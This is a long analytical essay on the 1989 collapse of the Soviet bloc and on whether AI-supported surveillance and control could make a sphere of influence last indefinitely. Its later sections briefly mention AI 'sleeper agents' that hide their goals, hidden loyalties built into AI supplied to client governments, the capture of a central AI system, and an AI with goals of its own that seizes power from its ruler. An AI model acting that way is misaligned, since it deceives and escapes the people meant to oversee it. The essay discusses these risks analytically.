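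AI could make a bigger difference by removing the safety of being in a crowd. Suppose the police can arrest 200 people in an evening. Each marcher's chance of arrest is one in two in a crowd of 400, but one in a hundred in a crowd of 20,000. This is why the rioters in Granovetter's model feel safer as their numbers grow. With facial recognition and phone records, the police can let everyone go home, identify all 20,000 and take away their jobs or travel rights over the following months. Thresholds for joining rise because the crowd no longer hides anyone.

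Protesters would still have some protection in numbers, because a government cannot dismiss half its workforce, at least while it needs workers. Records of who took part also lose most of their power to deter once a cascade has gone far enough that people expect the regime to fall before it can punish them. In Lohmann's account, surveillance might even make a protest more persuasive, because a crowd of cautious, respectable people reveals more about the depth of discontent when everyone knows that the cameras are on than the same crowd would without surveillance.

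### What watched people reveal

People who know they are being watched have more reason to pretend. A government that boasts of its surveillance can frighten citizens into obedience well beyond its real ability to monitor them. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. But the same fear also hides discontent from the government. Suppose 60 percent of citizens are discontented and a third of those say so online. The government sees 20 percent complaining. If new surveillance frightens all but a tenth of the discontented into silence, it sees 6 percent. It would see the same 6 percent if people were as frank as before and discontent had really fallen to 18 percent, so it might wrongly conclude that it had become more popular.

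Secret surveillance avoids this problem, because people who do not know about it have no reason to behave differently, but it also does not deter anyone. A ruler can use some systems openly and keep others secret, but arrests based on secret information gradually reveal that he has it. He can also rely on evidence that is harder to fake than what people say, such as what they search for, whom they visit and how long they watch a leader's speech. AI is much better than the Stasi was at drawing conclusions from such evidence. It would probably give a ruler a decent estimate of how many people dislike him, as the communist governments' secret polls did to some extent.

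He would still not know what would bring those people into the street. That depends on what they expect others to do, and they may change their minds about that within an hour of seeing a crowd. Useful data would have to come from such moments, which are rare. A system trained on thirty quiet years in East Germany would have had only one example of a national revolt, that of June 1953, which Soviet tanks ended. It might have learned that protests stay small, which was true in those years. A forecaster who told Honecker in August 1989 that the danger was high but the date unknowable would have been right, and Honecker would then have had to decide whether to open the borders or start making arrests.

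AI therefore makes this kind of failure less likely but does not rule it out. It makes it harder for organised groups to form, makes small protests less likely to grow and deprives individuals of the safety of a crowd. Evidence from China supports the claim about small protests. The evidence that AI can predict or stop a national revolt is weaker. When citizens are too afraid to complain, the government also becomes more vulnerable to inaccurate systems, to officials who supply bad data and to leaders who ignore unwelcome results.

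In a sphere of influence, a client government that depends on its patron's support would have reason to distort surveillance results to hide how unpopular it is. If the patron ran the surveillance system itself, it would see the discontent directly, and perhaps the client leaders' private doubts too. A hard-line Soviet leadership could have used that knowledge to replace a wavering government early.

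## Which explanation carries the most weight

Most of the governments that fell in 1989 had all five weaknesses, so their fall alone does not show which mattered most. Earlier crises in the bloc help to separate the effects of each, as do communist governments elsewhere that had some of the same problems and survived.

### How causes combine

An event cannot happen without its necessary conditions, while a sufficient condition brings it about on its own. A campfire needs fuel, air and a flame, so each is necessary and none is sufficient. A trigger sets off what other conditions have already made possible. The match that lit the fire was a trigger, and another match would have worked as well. Other causes only speed up the process, as wind does once the fire is burning.

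The police attack on marchers in Prague on 17 November 1989 looks like a trigger. The Berlin Wall was already open, and some other clash would probably have brought people onto the streets before long. News of successful protests in neighbouring countries mostly sped things up.

The number of weaknesses a ruler has to eliminate also depends on whether the regime falls only when all of them appear together or when any one appears. Suppose a regime has five possible weaknesses, each with an independent 20 percent chance of appearing in a given decade. If the regime falls only when all five appear together, its risk of falling is about 0.03 percent, and eliminating any one weakness reduces that risk to zero. If any one weakness is enough to bring the regime down, the risk is 67 percent. Eliminating one weakness then reduces the risk only to 59 percent, and halving the chance of each of the five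 still leaves it at 41 percent.

The client governments could use their own police and soldiers or rely on the Soviet army. Either was enough to keep them in power, so an opposition could win only if both failed. If each had a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, both would fail 1 percent of the time. But local leaders and policemen drew confidence from the Soviet army. If they failed eight times in ten when the Soviet army was absent, both would fail 8 percent of the time. The local forces were a much weaker backup than they looked because they depended on Soviet support.

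### Thirteen cases

Political scientist Martin Dimitrov's 2013 essay collection, *Why Communism Did Not Collapse*, treats fifteen communist regimes as one group. Ten fell between 1989 and 1991, and five survived: China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba. The table compares four of the survivors with the six bloc countries of 1989 and three earlier crises. The column on local repression covers both leaders who chose not to use force and enforcers who did not carry it out.

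| Case | Economy stagnates | Patron refuses force | Local repression fails | Outside news feeds protest | Discontent hidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland 1989 | Yes | Yes | Leaders negotiate | Partly | Mostly open | Falls |
| Hungary 1989 | Yes | Yes | Leaders negotiate | Yes | Partly | Falls |
| East Germany 1989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Falls |
| Czechoslovakia 1989 | Yes | Yes | Leaders resign | Yes | Yes | Falls |
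| Bulgaria 1989 | Slowing | Yes | Insiders remove leader | Yes | Partly | Falls |
| Romania 1989 | Severe hardship | Yes | Army changes sides | Yes | Yes | Falls |
| Hungary 1956 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Soviet army restores it |
| Czechoslovakia 1968 | Slowing | No | Leaders reform | Little | Mostly open | Invasion restores it |
| Poland 1981 | Slump | Doubtful | No | Little | Mostly open | Survives |
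| China 1989 | No | No patron | No | Partly | Partly | Survives |
| North Korea, 1990s | Severe decline | Loses Soviet aid | No | Little | Unknown | Survives |
| Cuba, 1990s | Severe decline | Loses Soviet aid | No | Unclear | Unknown | Survives |
| Vietnam since 1986 | No | Loses Soviet aid | Untested | Little | Unknown | Survives |

Hungary is the most useful comparison. The Soviet army restored its communist regime after a revolution toppled it in 1956, but nobody restored it when it gave way again, much more quietly, in 1989. The other columns differ less between the two years, or differ in the wrong direction, since the 1956 revolution was far more violent than anything Hungarians did in 1989.

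Moscow's refusal cannot explain why the Asian governments and Cuba survived, because they relied on their own forces rather than a foreign army to control their people, and those forces held. All thirteen cases fit the rule that a communist government fell when nobody with enough force was willing to use it on the government's behalf. But the rule is partly circular, since anyone who knows that a government fell will find some point at which its forces failed.

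### Beijing, June 1989

China had the largest protests of 1989 and the bloodiest response. Its leaders had disagreed about political reform for years. Deng Xiaoping, the dominant figure, wanted markets without political competition. After student demonstrations in late 1986, the party dismissed its general secretary, Hu Yaobang, whom conservatives thought too tolerant of liberal ideas. His successor, Zhao Ziyang, favoured some political reform, but a failed attempt to free prices in 1988 set off panic buying and damaged his standing.

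Hu's death in April 1989 brought students out to mourn him. According to the political scientist Thomas Bernstein in Dimitrov's volume, the movement spread to an estimated 170 cities and drew in workers, and some private businessmen gave material help. People were angry about inflation and corruption. Zhao and several other leaders wanted to talk to the students, but Deng sided with the conservatives and called the protests counter-revolutionary turmoil. The students knew about the split, which encouraged them to continue. They also wanted the government to recognise their independent organisations, as Poland's had just recognised Solidarity, but it refused.

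The leadership declared martial law in May, but crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter Beijing, and the soldiers withdrew. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters. His superiors replaced and later imprisoned him, and his army went in without him. The leadership also called up units from other parts of the country. On the night of 3–4 June the troops forced their way to the centre of the city, killing hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Zhao lost his post and spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

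China's enforcers were therefore not perfectly reliable either. The outcomes differed partly because Deng had two weeks to find commanders who would obey, while the police chief in Leipzig had less than an hour to decide what to do about a crowd far larger than he had planned for. Deng also had more than forty years of military and political leadership behind him, and enough authority to have persuaded the generals to accept tight budgets for a decade. Gorbachev had no military background, and his high command increasingly distrusted him.

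Dimitrov identifies two conditions that let the Chinese leaders use force successfully. The leaders kept tight control of the army and state security, and they had reports that support for the government was very high outside the big university cities. His source for the reports is *The Tiananmen Papers*, a collection of leaked documents whose authenticity some scholars question. But such high support is plausible even without the documents, because about 80 percent of Chinese people lived in the countryside and the reforms had raised rural incomes sharply. In Eastern Europe, both peasants and city-dwellers were dissatisfied.

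Gorbachev had been in Beijing for a summit in mid-May, while demonstrators filled Tiananmen Square. Kramer writes that the massacre gave him a stark example of the violence he wanted to avoid in the Warsaw Pact countries, and that it helped spur the change in Soviet policy. The massacre cannot have started that change, since the Politburo had secretly decided in the spring not to intervene. It probably made the decision harder to reverse.

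Hard-line leaders in Europe thought the Chinese had shown that force could save their regimes. According to Dimitrov, Honecker did not use it because neither Gorbachev nor the Stasi supported him. The claim about the Stasi is doubtful, because the day before the decisive march in Leipzig its chief had ordered his men to carry pistols and prepare for offensive action. Ceaușescu and Ramiz Alia, the communist ruler of Albania, followed events in Beijing closely and chose to shoot. Ceaușescu had publicly backed the Chinese government, which rewarded him with a visit from a Politburo member that November. He and Alia both greatly overestimated their popularity and the loyalty of their forces. The shootings in Timișoara and Bucharest, and the violence in Tirana in 1990, hastened the fall of their regimes.

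Using force therefore saved one government and hastened the end of two others. Willingness to use it was not enough to keep a ruler in power, and no ruler could be sure in advance that his soldiers would stay loyal.

### Why other communist governments survived

Dimitrov argues that communist regimes last when they keep adapting and become more likely to collapse when they stop, and that force alone does not explain long survival. They can adapt by reforming the economy, replacing Marxism with nationalism, bringing potential rivals into the party, or giving citizens ways to complain about officials and get an answer. China and Vietnam fit this well. Between the start of each country's reforms and 2011, China's economy grew by an average of 8.8 percent a year and Vietnam's by 6.9 percent.

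North Korea fits this explanation badly. Before 2012 it made only one of these changes, adopting a militant nationalism, while its economy shrank and it remained extremely repressive. Dimitrov accepts that a regime can survive a long economic decline if it can repress opponents or point to a believable foreign threat, but those exceptions are broad enough to cover most of the difficult cases. There is also a risk of judging which reforms were "adaptive" by which regimes survived, since semi-competitive elections and televised parliamentary debates helped Vietnam's party and damaged the Soviet one.

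He also concludes that a regime's origins made no difference, because some revolutionary regimes survived and others did not. But his own list suggests that origins may have mattered. Four of the eight regimes that he says came to power through revolution survived, compared with one of the other seven. This is weak evidence, because even if origins were irrelevant, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the revolutionary regimes about 18 percent of the time. Still, it makes sense that parties that had won power with their own armies could later rely on those armies.

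Even the surviving regimes are far from lock-in. By 2000 the average communist regime in Dimitrov's comparison had lasted 46 years, which is shorter than many human lives. That was still longer than the average for any other kind of dictatorship in the comparison, including undemocratic monarchies (35 years) and other one-party regimes (29 years).

### Was Moscow's refusal necessary, and was it enough?

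Kramer calls the change in Soviet policy a prerequisite for the events of 1989 but "hardly sufficient". The comparison with 1956 and 1968 strongly supports calling it a prerequisite, at least for the four countries where Soviet troops were stationed. Romania is less clear, because it had no Soviet garrison and its ruler had long kept his distance from Moscow. Albania's regime also fell, even though the country had left the Warsaw Pact in 1968 and had no Soviet protection to lose. The change in policy was therefore necessary only where Moscow would otherwise have intervened to save the regime.

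Events outside the communist world support the same explanation. Dimitrov compares 1989 to the Arab uprisings of 2011, when the United States declined to support allied rulers in Egypt, Tunisia and Yemen, and their opponents gained strength. But in Bahrain, Saudi Arabia sent troops and the monarchy survived.

Poland in 1981 suggests that Moscow's refusal to intervene was not enough to cause the collapse. The Nation's *Empire Falls* (2009), an essay on three histories of the collapse, reports the view that Moscow could not have contemplated sending troops into Poland while its army was fighting in Afghanistan, though historians disagree about this. If that view is right, the Polish party survived its worst crisis even though Moscow was already unwilling to invade, because the party's own forces obeyed and the Poles still feared the Soviet army. People's beliefs about what Moscow would do may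 have mattered as much as its actual intentions.

In 1989 people learned mainly by testing Soviet limits that Moscow would not intervene. The Soviet foreign ministry's spokesman did not announce the "Frank Sinatra doctrine", under which each country would do things its own way, until 25 October. On 4 December the five states that had invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 condemned the invasion. Roberts considers this final repudiation of the Brezhnev Doctrine a consequence of the revolutions rather than a cause, although he thinks the doctrine's earlier weakening contributed to them.

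The governments in East Berlin, Prague, Sofia and Bucharest stayed in power for more than half a year after the Politburo's secret decision. This is weak evidence that they could have survived it, because a government can take months to fall after losing support it needs. Cuba, North Korea and Vietnam are better evidence. All three lost Soviet support and stayed in power with only their own police and armies to protect them.

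### Three rival rankings

The best argument for putting economics first is that it explains why the Soviet Union and its clients weakened in the same years. The Nation summarises the historian Constantine Pleshakov's view that communist rule rested on an unwritten contract, in which people accepted the party partly because it gave them free health care, housing and education. The governments borrowed to keep providing these benefits. When Krenz asked Gorbachev for money in autumn 1989, Gorbachev said the Soviet Union was in no condition to help. On this view, Moscow's refusal to use force and the local leaders' loss of nerve both resulted from economic failure.

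The failure would also have been hard to repair. China began its reforms by letting peasants farm for themselves, but industrial countries had less to gain from better farming, and China's output per head in 1978 was only 22 percent of Eastern Europe's. Poland had never collectivised its farms, yet it had one of the worst growth records in the bloc. Soviet planners also allocated nearly 50,000 products centrally, whereas Chinese planners had never allocated more than 800.

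But economic failure does not distinguish the governments that fell from those that survived. The governments of North Korea and Cuba survived severe economic decline, and Poland's party had survived a much deeper slump in 1981–82. China's protests broke out after a decade of rapid growth, so a crisis did not require stagnation. That growth then helped China's leaders by keeping the countryside on their side when they used force in the cities.

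Those who put popular movements first can point out that communist leaders rarely offered free elections to people who were not demanding them. They can also credit the movements with part of Moscow's decision, since Gorbachev wanted to avoid another Hungary or Poland, and Hungarians and Poles had made those crises so costly to suppress. The later revolutions also drew on earlier efforts elsewhere. The British writer Timothy Garton Ash observed that change took ten years in Poland, ten weeks in East Germany and ten days in Czechoslovakia. The Czechs and Slovaks could move so quickly because others had already risked testing how Moscow would respond.

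But equally brave movements had failed before, and others were failing at the time. In Panama, peaceful opposition could not remove General Manuel Noriega even after he decisively lost the May 1989 election. He fell only after the United States invaded that December. Roberts, who is sympathetic to civil resistance, calls the changes in the Soviet Union "the essential precondition" for the upheaval in Eastern Europe.

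The third ranking puts the communist establishments first, and Bulgaria is its best case. About 9,000 people demonstrated in Sofia on 3 November, and a week later the party's own leaders removed Zhivkov. A crowd of that size could not have forced them to. In The Nation's classification, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia negotiated an end to communist rule, insiders staged coups in East Germany and Bulgaria, and only Romania had a revolution from below. So insiders managed the change in five of the six countries. Dimitrov also notes that reforms in Bulgaria and the Soviet Union cut the central party staff by two-fifths, which angered insiders whose loyalty the leaders needed.

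However, these insiders were responding to events. Zhivkov fell the day after the Berlin Wall opened. China's leadership was also divided, but the party kept power because the side that wanted to use force won. A divided elite endangers a regime, but the outcome depends on who controls the army.

On this evidence, Moscow's decision best explains why these governments fell in 1989 and not earlier. The failure of local repression comes second because it was also necessary, but in several countries it resulted largely from Moscow's decision. Widespread discontent was necessary too, but it had existed for decades. Hidden discontent and news from neighbouring countries explain why the collapse was so fast better than they explain why it happened. Economic stagnation made every other failure more likely but was not decisive in any single country. The client governments could have survived much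 poverty, bad news and unpopularity if one source of force had remained dependable.

### A different Soviet leader

If one man's policy mattered this much, the bloc's fate may have depended on the Politburo's choice of leader in March 1985. A few men in one room made that decision, so it is easy to imagine a different choice. They did not think they were choosing a liberator. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister who nominated Gorbachev, promised his colleagues that the new leader had "iron teeth".

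The prediction that the bloc would have survived under another leader assumes that he would have avoided far-reaching political reform, stayed willing to use force, kept his colleagues behind him, and either lived through the decade or handed over to someone who agreed with him. If each of these four conditions was 80 percent likely given the ones before, the chance of all four was only 41 percent, though the bloc might also have survived some other way.

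There is good evidence that the old policy would have continued unless someone changed it. Gorbachev himself followed it during his first years in office. In December 1986 Soviet commanders were still planning to use airborne assault troops on a large scale in joint Warsaw Pact offensives. Kramer thinks the policy of 1989 would have been impossible in 1985 or 1986 even if Gorbachev had wanted it, because he first had to replace many of the officials who would have stopped him.

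It is harder to know how a hard-liner would have behaved in a crisis. The closest test came in August 1991, when leading figures from the army, the government and the KGB tried to seize power in Moscow and gave up within three days. By then, several years of public criticism had weakened the army and the party, so their failure is weak evidence of what a secure hard-line leadership would have done in 1989.

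Imagining a different Soviet leader changes several causes at once. Gorbachev refused to send in the army, but he also encouraged reformers across the bloc, let the Soviet press publish unwelcome truths and unsettled the leaders of the client states. Under someone else, there might have been no crisis to suppress in 1989. The thought experiment therefore supports the claim that Gorbachev mattered, but it cannot show how much of his effect came from refusing to use force. It is reasonable to conclude that the bloc could have survived past 1989, but we can only guess whether it would have lasted until 1999.

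### Why six collapses are not six tests

A single decision in Moscow applied to all six governments that fell in 1989, so they are not six independent tests of any explanation. For the same reason, the decision cannot explain the differences between them. The evidence that it was important comes from comparing 1989 with earlier years, when much else was different too, including debt levels and relations with the West.

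Each collapse also made the next more likely, an effect social scientists call diffusion. In a chapter of Dimitrov's volume, Kramer traces how its direction changed. From 1986 to 1988, reform spread mainly from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. In 1989, Poland and Hungary influenced both the Soviet Union and their hard-line neighbours. In 1990–91, the main influence ran from Eastern Europe back into the Soviet Union and helped break it up.

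If six unconnected governments each had a 10 percent chance of falling in a given year, the chance of all six falling that year would be one in a million. But if each fall raised the next government's chance to 80 percent, the other five would all follow the first about a third of the time. Someone who ignored these connections would look for an enormous cause behind the six collapses, when much of the explanation might lie in Poland, where the first government fell.

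Diffusion can also make an event less likely elsewhere, but this is much harder to detect because nobody can count the protests that didn't happen. Dimitrov seems too confident in writing that the killings in faraway Beijing were simply not relevant to protesters in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. East Germany's leaders had publicly endorsed the killings, and some people may have stayed at home out of fear.

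The surviving regimes are not independent cases either. Chinese leaders commissioned years of research on the Soviet collapse, and most of the analysts blamed Gorbachev. The party concluded that it must not open up politically, and it tightened its policy towards ethnic minorities. China's survival since 1989 is therefore partly a result of the Soviet collapse, the case scholars compare it with.

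## Whether a sphere controlled with AI would last

In 1989 the client governments fell because nobody with enough force was willing to use it for them. A great power that kept its will to use force, and needed few people to carry it out, could avoid that outcome. AI would also ease most of the bloc's other weaknesses. Together these points suggest that AI could produce within-sphere lock-in:

1. Spheres of influence have failed through a small number of channels.
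2. AI closes or narrows those channels.
3. AI opens no new channel of comparable size.
4. A sphere controlled with AI would therefore last for a very long time.

The five channels come from explanations of a single collapse, so there is little evidence that spheres fail in only a few ways. They omit defeat in war, which ended the German and Japanese spheres in 1945. A list based on one collapse also omits causes that would have acted later, which statisticians call competing risks. For example, a drug that prevents heart attacks leaves more people alive to develop cancer. Similarly, if the bloc had survived 1989, it might have fallen to a power struggle in Moscow or to the nationalist movements that helped break up the Soviet Union in 1991.

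The AI of 2026 makes the known routes to collapse less likely but rules none of them out, and it shifts some of the weakness to whoever controls the machines. Much more advanced AI could do more. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a Forethought essay, describes a scenario in which Stalin trains an AI system to closely imitate his personality and gives copies of it every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. His regime would then have no succession and no reluctant soldiers. The essay also predicts that most new minds will eventually be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, so a dictator could have subjects who sincerely support him and need no surveillance. But designing new minds would not change the minds of people already living in a client state, and both ideas require technology that nobody has.

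### How long a sphere survives at a constant risk

Suppose a sphere can end in four ways: economic failure, a change of heart at the centre, disobedient enforcers, or a protest cascade, which here combines outside news and hidden discontent. Each has a 1 percent chance of ending the sphere in any year, independently of the others. The sphere's chance of surviving one year is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1 percent. Its chance of surviving *t* years is 0.961ᵗ, which falls to one half after

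ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.961 ≈ 17 years.

This is the median survival time. The table shows how it changes when AI removes or reduces some of the risks, or adds a new one.

| Yearly risks | Median survival | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four old risks of 1% | 17 years | 2% |
| Four old risks, each halved to 0.5% | 35 years | 13% |
| One old risk of 1% (AI closes three) | 69 years | 37% |
| One old risk of 1% and a new risk of 0.5% | 46 years | 22% |
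| Only the new risk of 0.5% (AI closes all four) | 138 years | 61% |

The rates are invented. A sphere with the risks in the top row would have a one-in-five chance of lasting about forty years, as the bloc did. Halving every risk, which is closer to what the AI of 2026 might achieve, would prolong the sphere much less than removing three of the risks.

To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a sphere would need a total risk below 0.07 percent a year, or about one in 1,400. Even if AI removed all four old risks, a new one of 0.5 percent a year would leave less than a 1 percent chance of lasting that long. The premise that AI adds no new risk of comparable size is therefore too weak, because it allows a new risk half the size of each old one. With that risk, the sphere would probably last much longer than before, but it would not be locked in.

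The best reply is that the risk need not stay constant. If the yearly risk of collapse started at 4 percent and rulers halved it every decade, the sphere would have about a 44 percent chance of never collapsing. This is the arithmetic behind Forethought's "lock-in escape velocity". The essay gives reasons to expect the risk to fall: better forecasts would prevent some of the mistakes by which rulers lose power, and new inventions would eventually become rarer, so they would upset the order less often. But the risk would have to keep falling indefinitely. If it levelled off, even at 0.5 percent, the sphere would eventually collapse. The Soviet Union tightened its control after each crisis, but debts and subsidies also grew, so the bloc's yearly risk may well have risen.

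### When failures are linked

The calculation treats the risks as independent, but in 1989 they were not. Moscow's refusal to send troops also weakened the client leaders' resolve and, once people suspected it, made protest safer. In the extreme case, the four risks of 1 percent would be one event with four symptoms. The sphere's median survival would then be 69 years even without AI, and suppressing three of the symptoms would not extend it. Preventing the underlying event would remove the danger. A ruler would therefore learn very little from counting the weaknesses AI had fixed without knowing which ones caused the others.

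If a collapse required all four failures in the same year, and each still had an independent 1 percent chance, the yearly risk would be one in 100 million and the median survival 69 million years. No political order is that safe, so the calculation is almost certainly wrong to treat the failures as independent.

More realistically, the sphere falls only if the patron's army and the client's own police both fail in the same year. If each independently fails in 10 percent of years, the median survival is 69 years. Now suppose one AI system takes over both jobs and fails in only 2 percent of years, a fifth as often as either did. The median survival drops to 34 years, because the sphere no longer has a backup. The Soviet bloc would have lost less from such a merger, since its police already relied on the expectation of Soviet help. Still, the example shows that AI can improve every part of a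 system of control and shorten the system's life. Whether it does depends partly on who runs the AI.

### Client governments that run their own AI

A client government with its own surveillance system and autonomous weapons needs its patron less. The bloc's armies could not resist a Soviet invasion. If Dubček had commanded weapons that did not depend on soldiers' willingness to fight, invading his country might have meant far greater losses than Brezhnev was willing to accept. A hard-liner could use the same weapons to defy a reforming patron. If they had protected Honecker from his own population, he would have had less reason to care what Gorbachev thought.

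AI could therefore make every dictatorship in a sphere more durable while the sphere itself came apart.

The current trade in surveillance systems shows how clients might acquire these means. China sells facial-recognition and "safe city" systems to governments of many kinds. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues argue in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (2026) that the buyers may gain more than China has. China built its digital tools over decades on top of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. A government without that network could not have built such a system, but it can now buy key parts ready-made. The countries they discuss, including Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Indonesia, are customers rather than clients in the Soviet sense. In a real sphere, though, the weakest client governments, which depend most on their patron,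 might gain most.

The equipment can also outlast the government that bought it. Carrozza and colleagues point out that once officials have connected a facial-recognition network to the national identity database, it is difficult to remove, whoever is in power. A government that broke with its patron would inherit the network and could use it against the patron's supporters.

A patron could try to keep control of AI it had supplied by withholding updates and chips, or by building in a hidden loyalty to itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists foreign adversaries among those who might insert such loyalties, and notes that researchers have already demonstrated AI "sleeper agents" that hide their real goals until they can act on them. A client government might never find the hidden loyalty, but if it did, it would have a strong reason to look for another supplier.

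An automated treaty would be more open. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that two countries could align all their military and police AI with an agreement between them. Each would have to verify the other's systems, which would require a much better understanding of how AI works internally. A Warsaw Pact built this way could have made every allied army refuse to defend a government that abandoned communism. It could also have obliged the Soviet army to intervene, and Gorbachev's ministers could not have avoided that obligation in 1989 by declaring the wording too vague. A patron that wanted to stay free to act as it chose would need a treaty that bound only its clients, and a client strong enough to refuse would not sign one.

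### One system for the whole sphere

The patron could instead run the AI itself and give client governments only limited access. This would make defiance harder, but a single failure could affect every client at once.

Suppose a patron controls six client states, each through a separate AI system with an independent 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. Within ten years, the patron has a 70 percent chance of losing at least one client, but only about a one in 27,000 chance of losing all six. If one central system with the same annual chance of failing controls every client, the patron has an 18 percent chance of losing all six and would otherwise lose none. The average loss is about 1.1 clients in both cases. But a patron can often recover a single client, as the Soviet Union did in 1953, 1956 and 1968, while it could hardly recover six if the failed system also ran the patron's own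 army.

Separate systems would not be fully independent. News of one collapse would encourage people elsewhere, and the systems might share suppliers. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that a handful of firms dominate advanced chip production and a similarly small group controls the most capable models. Six client governments could each own a different system and still depend on the same chip or underlying model.

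A central system could fail if its leader changed policy. In 1989 the client governments kept going for months because they did not know that Moscow had decided against intervention. A reforming leader with a central system could shut down the client governments' surveillance and drones in an afternoon. He could also keep the system running and use it to remove the hard-liners, which Gorbachev could not easily do.

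A technical fault might do similar damage even if no one had changed their mind. If a bad update stopped the system recognising officials' credentials, police in six countries would lose access at the same time. Engineers might restore access within hours, and most such faults would not bring down a government. They would be dangerous mainly during a crisis, when people were already testing whether the state could respond.

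Somebody could also capture the system. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, and how attackers with advanced hacking abilities could seize autonomous weapons an army had already deployed. A ruler might also unknowingly rely on AI with goals of its own, which would help him take power and later take it from him. The client states would not necessarily become free, because the new master would have the same surveillance and weapons. The sphere might survive under that master, with a different political system.

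Forethought advises democracies to buy military AI from several independent providers and to let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A dominant power would also benefit from having several providers, since one fault would be less likely to disable everything. But each provider would be another group that could disobey or offer its services to a client government, so the dominant power would be accepting more of the political risk that it had centralised the system to avoid.

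### Rulers misled by their own systems

A ruler who relied on a single AI system would see the whole sphere through it. Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which AI performs worse when it learns from people who are hiding what they think. In an experiment using data on Chinese censorship, AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. The drop in accuracy was larger in times of crisis, when people revealed their true preferences, and more data did not easily fix it.

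The experiment measured how well AI could censor, not how well it could predict a revolt, but the same difficulty probably affects both. In a sphere, data from the most frightened populations would be the least informative, and the system would be least reliable when one of those populations lost its fear.

A patron can make its data less reliable by how it uses them. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a patron judged client leaders by an AI-generated unrest score, they would find ways to lower the score, including some that did not reduce unrest. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have an interest in exaggerating how accurate the systems are.

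In a study summarised in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism*, Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez find that AI can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, lower their cost and obscure who is accountable for them. If an AI system's decisions are opaque, a client leader may welcome being able to blame it for an unpopular arrest. His patron would then find it harder to tell whether the leader or the system had made the mistake.

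Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such errors to produce "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosens it when the public reacts. Their main example is China, which suddenly abandoned its Covid restrictions in December 2022. But the Communist Party kept power, so the reversal may be as much evidence that it could correct a mistake as that its system was brittle. Corrections are harder to contain in a sphere, because a concession that calms one country shows people in neighboring countries that protest works, as Poland's did in 1989.

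Gomes (2026) models an autocracy that invests in digital surveillance. In the numerical results, deep autocracy can coexist with rapid progress in AI as long as surveillance is effective. When surveillance is ineffective, deeper autocracy is accompanied by declines in AI technology, output and welfare. The model sets the depth of autocracy and the effectiveness of surveillance separately. If repression spoils the data, as the censorship experiment suggests, the prosperous outcome would be harder to reach than the model implies.

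### Pressure from a rival sphere

A sphere that fell behind in AI would also face rivals with better AI. West Germany bought Hungary's cooperation in 1989 with credit, and a richer rival could make similar offers to any client able to accept them. The rival could also attack the control system directly, which would be especially dangerous if every client depended on the same system.

Some people in the AI industry want democracies to compete in this way. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. His position gives him a commercial interest in the question, but governments would have reason to do much of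 this anyway.

Great powers might keep their spheres indefinitely, despite their rivalry, if defence were much easier than attack. Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* discusses such a world, in which even fairly weak states can hold their territory. Earlier periods of this kind ended when somebody invented a better means of attack, but the essay suggests that advanced technology could make the next such period permanent.

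This would protect a sphere from its rivals but could also protect clients from their patron. If a small country could hold off any invader, a patron could not repeat the invasion of Czechoslovakia unless it controlled the client's defences. The essay also covers the opposite case, in which rapid progress turns one country's small lead in AI into overwhelming superiority. The leading country's sphere would have no serious rival, and every other sphere might last only as long as the leading country allowed.

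### The debate over durable AI-supported rule

The law professor Tokson argues in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025) that AI entrenches authoritarian regimes because it makes surveillance cheap and reduces the number of people a commander must recruit. He describes checkpoints already deployed in Xinjiang that detect when Uyghurs, a persecuted minority, reach the edge of their neighbourhood. Chinese police robots can recognise a wanted person and follow him until officers arrive. Tokson also cites early evidence that fewer people protest after security agencies acquire AI.

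Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. But they point out that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in public protests while digital control has grown. They add that censorship and surveillance can feed discontent, as Honecker's ban on *Sputnik* did.

Protests might have increased faster without surveillance, so a rising count does not show that surveillance is failing. Many of the disputes also concern unpaid wages, seized land or polluted water, which a government can often settle without risking its hold on power. Neither side's evidence covers enough time to show whether AI makes a regime last longer, but it does support the conclusion that AI suppresses some protest and leaves many of its causes in place.

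The disagreement about force depends on machines that police have barely begun to use. Tokson recalls that in December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. When a party spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, he backed down. Tokson argues that a machine would feel no shame. But Lian (2026) objects in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing". That objection holds as long as regimes need people to act on what the cameras find.

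The Decoder reports that Amodei lists four ways advanced AI could help autocracies oppress their citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI strategic advisers. These would help a ruler deal with disobedient soldiers, hidden opposition, unwelcome news and bad decisions, but they would not keep him committed to the order if he came to think it wrong.

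The political scientist Ian Bremmer's "J-curve" describes how a closed country that opens up becomes less stable before it becomes more stable. In the Oman Observer, he now suggests that AI may make closed systems more stable than open ones. AI might also make a leader like Gorbachev overconfident about surviving an attempt to open the system.

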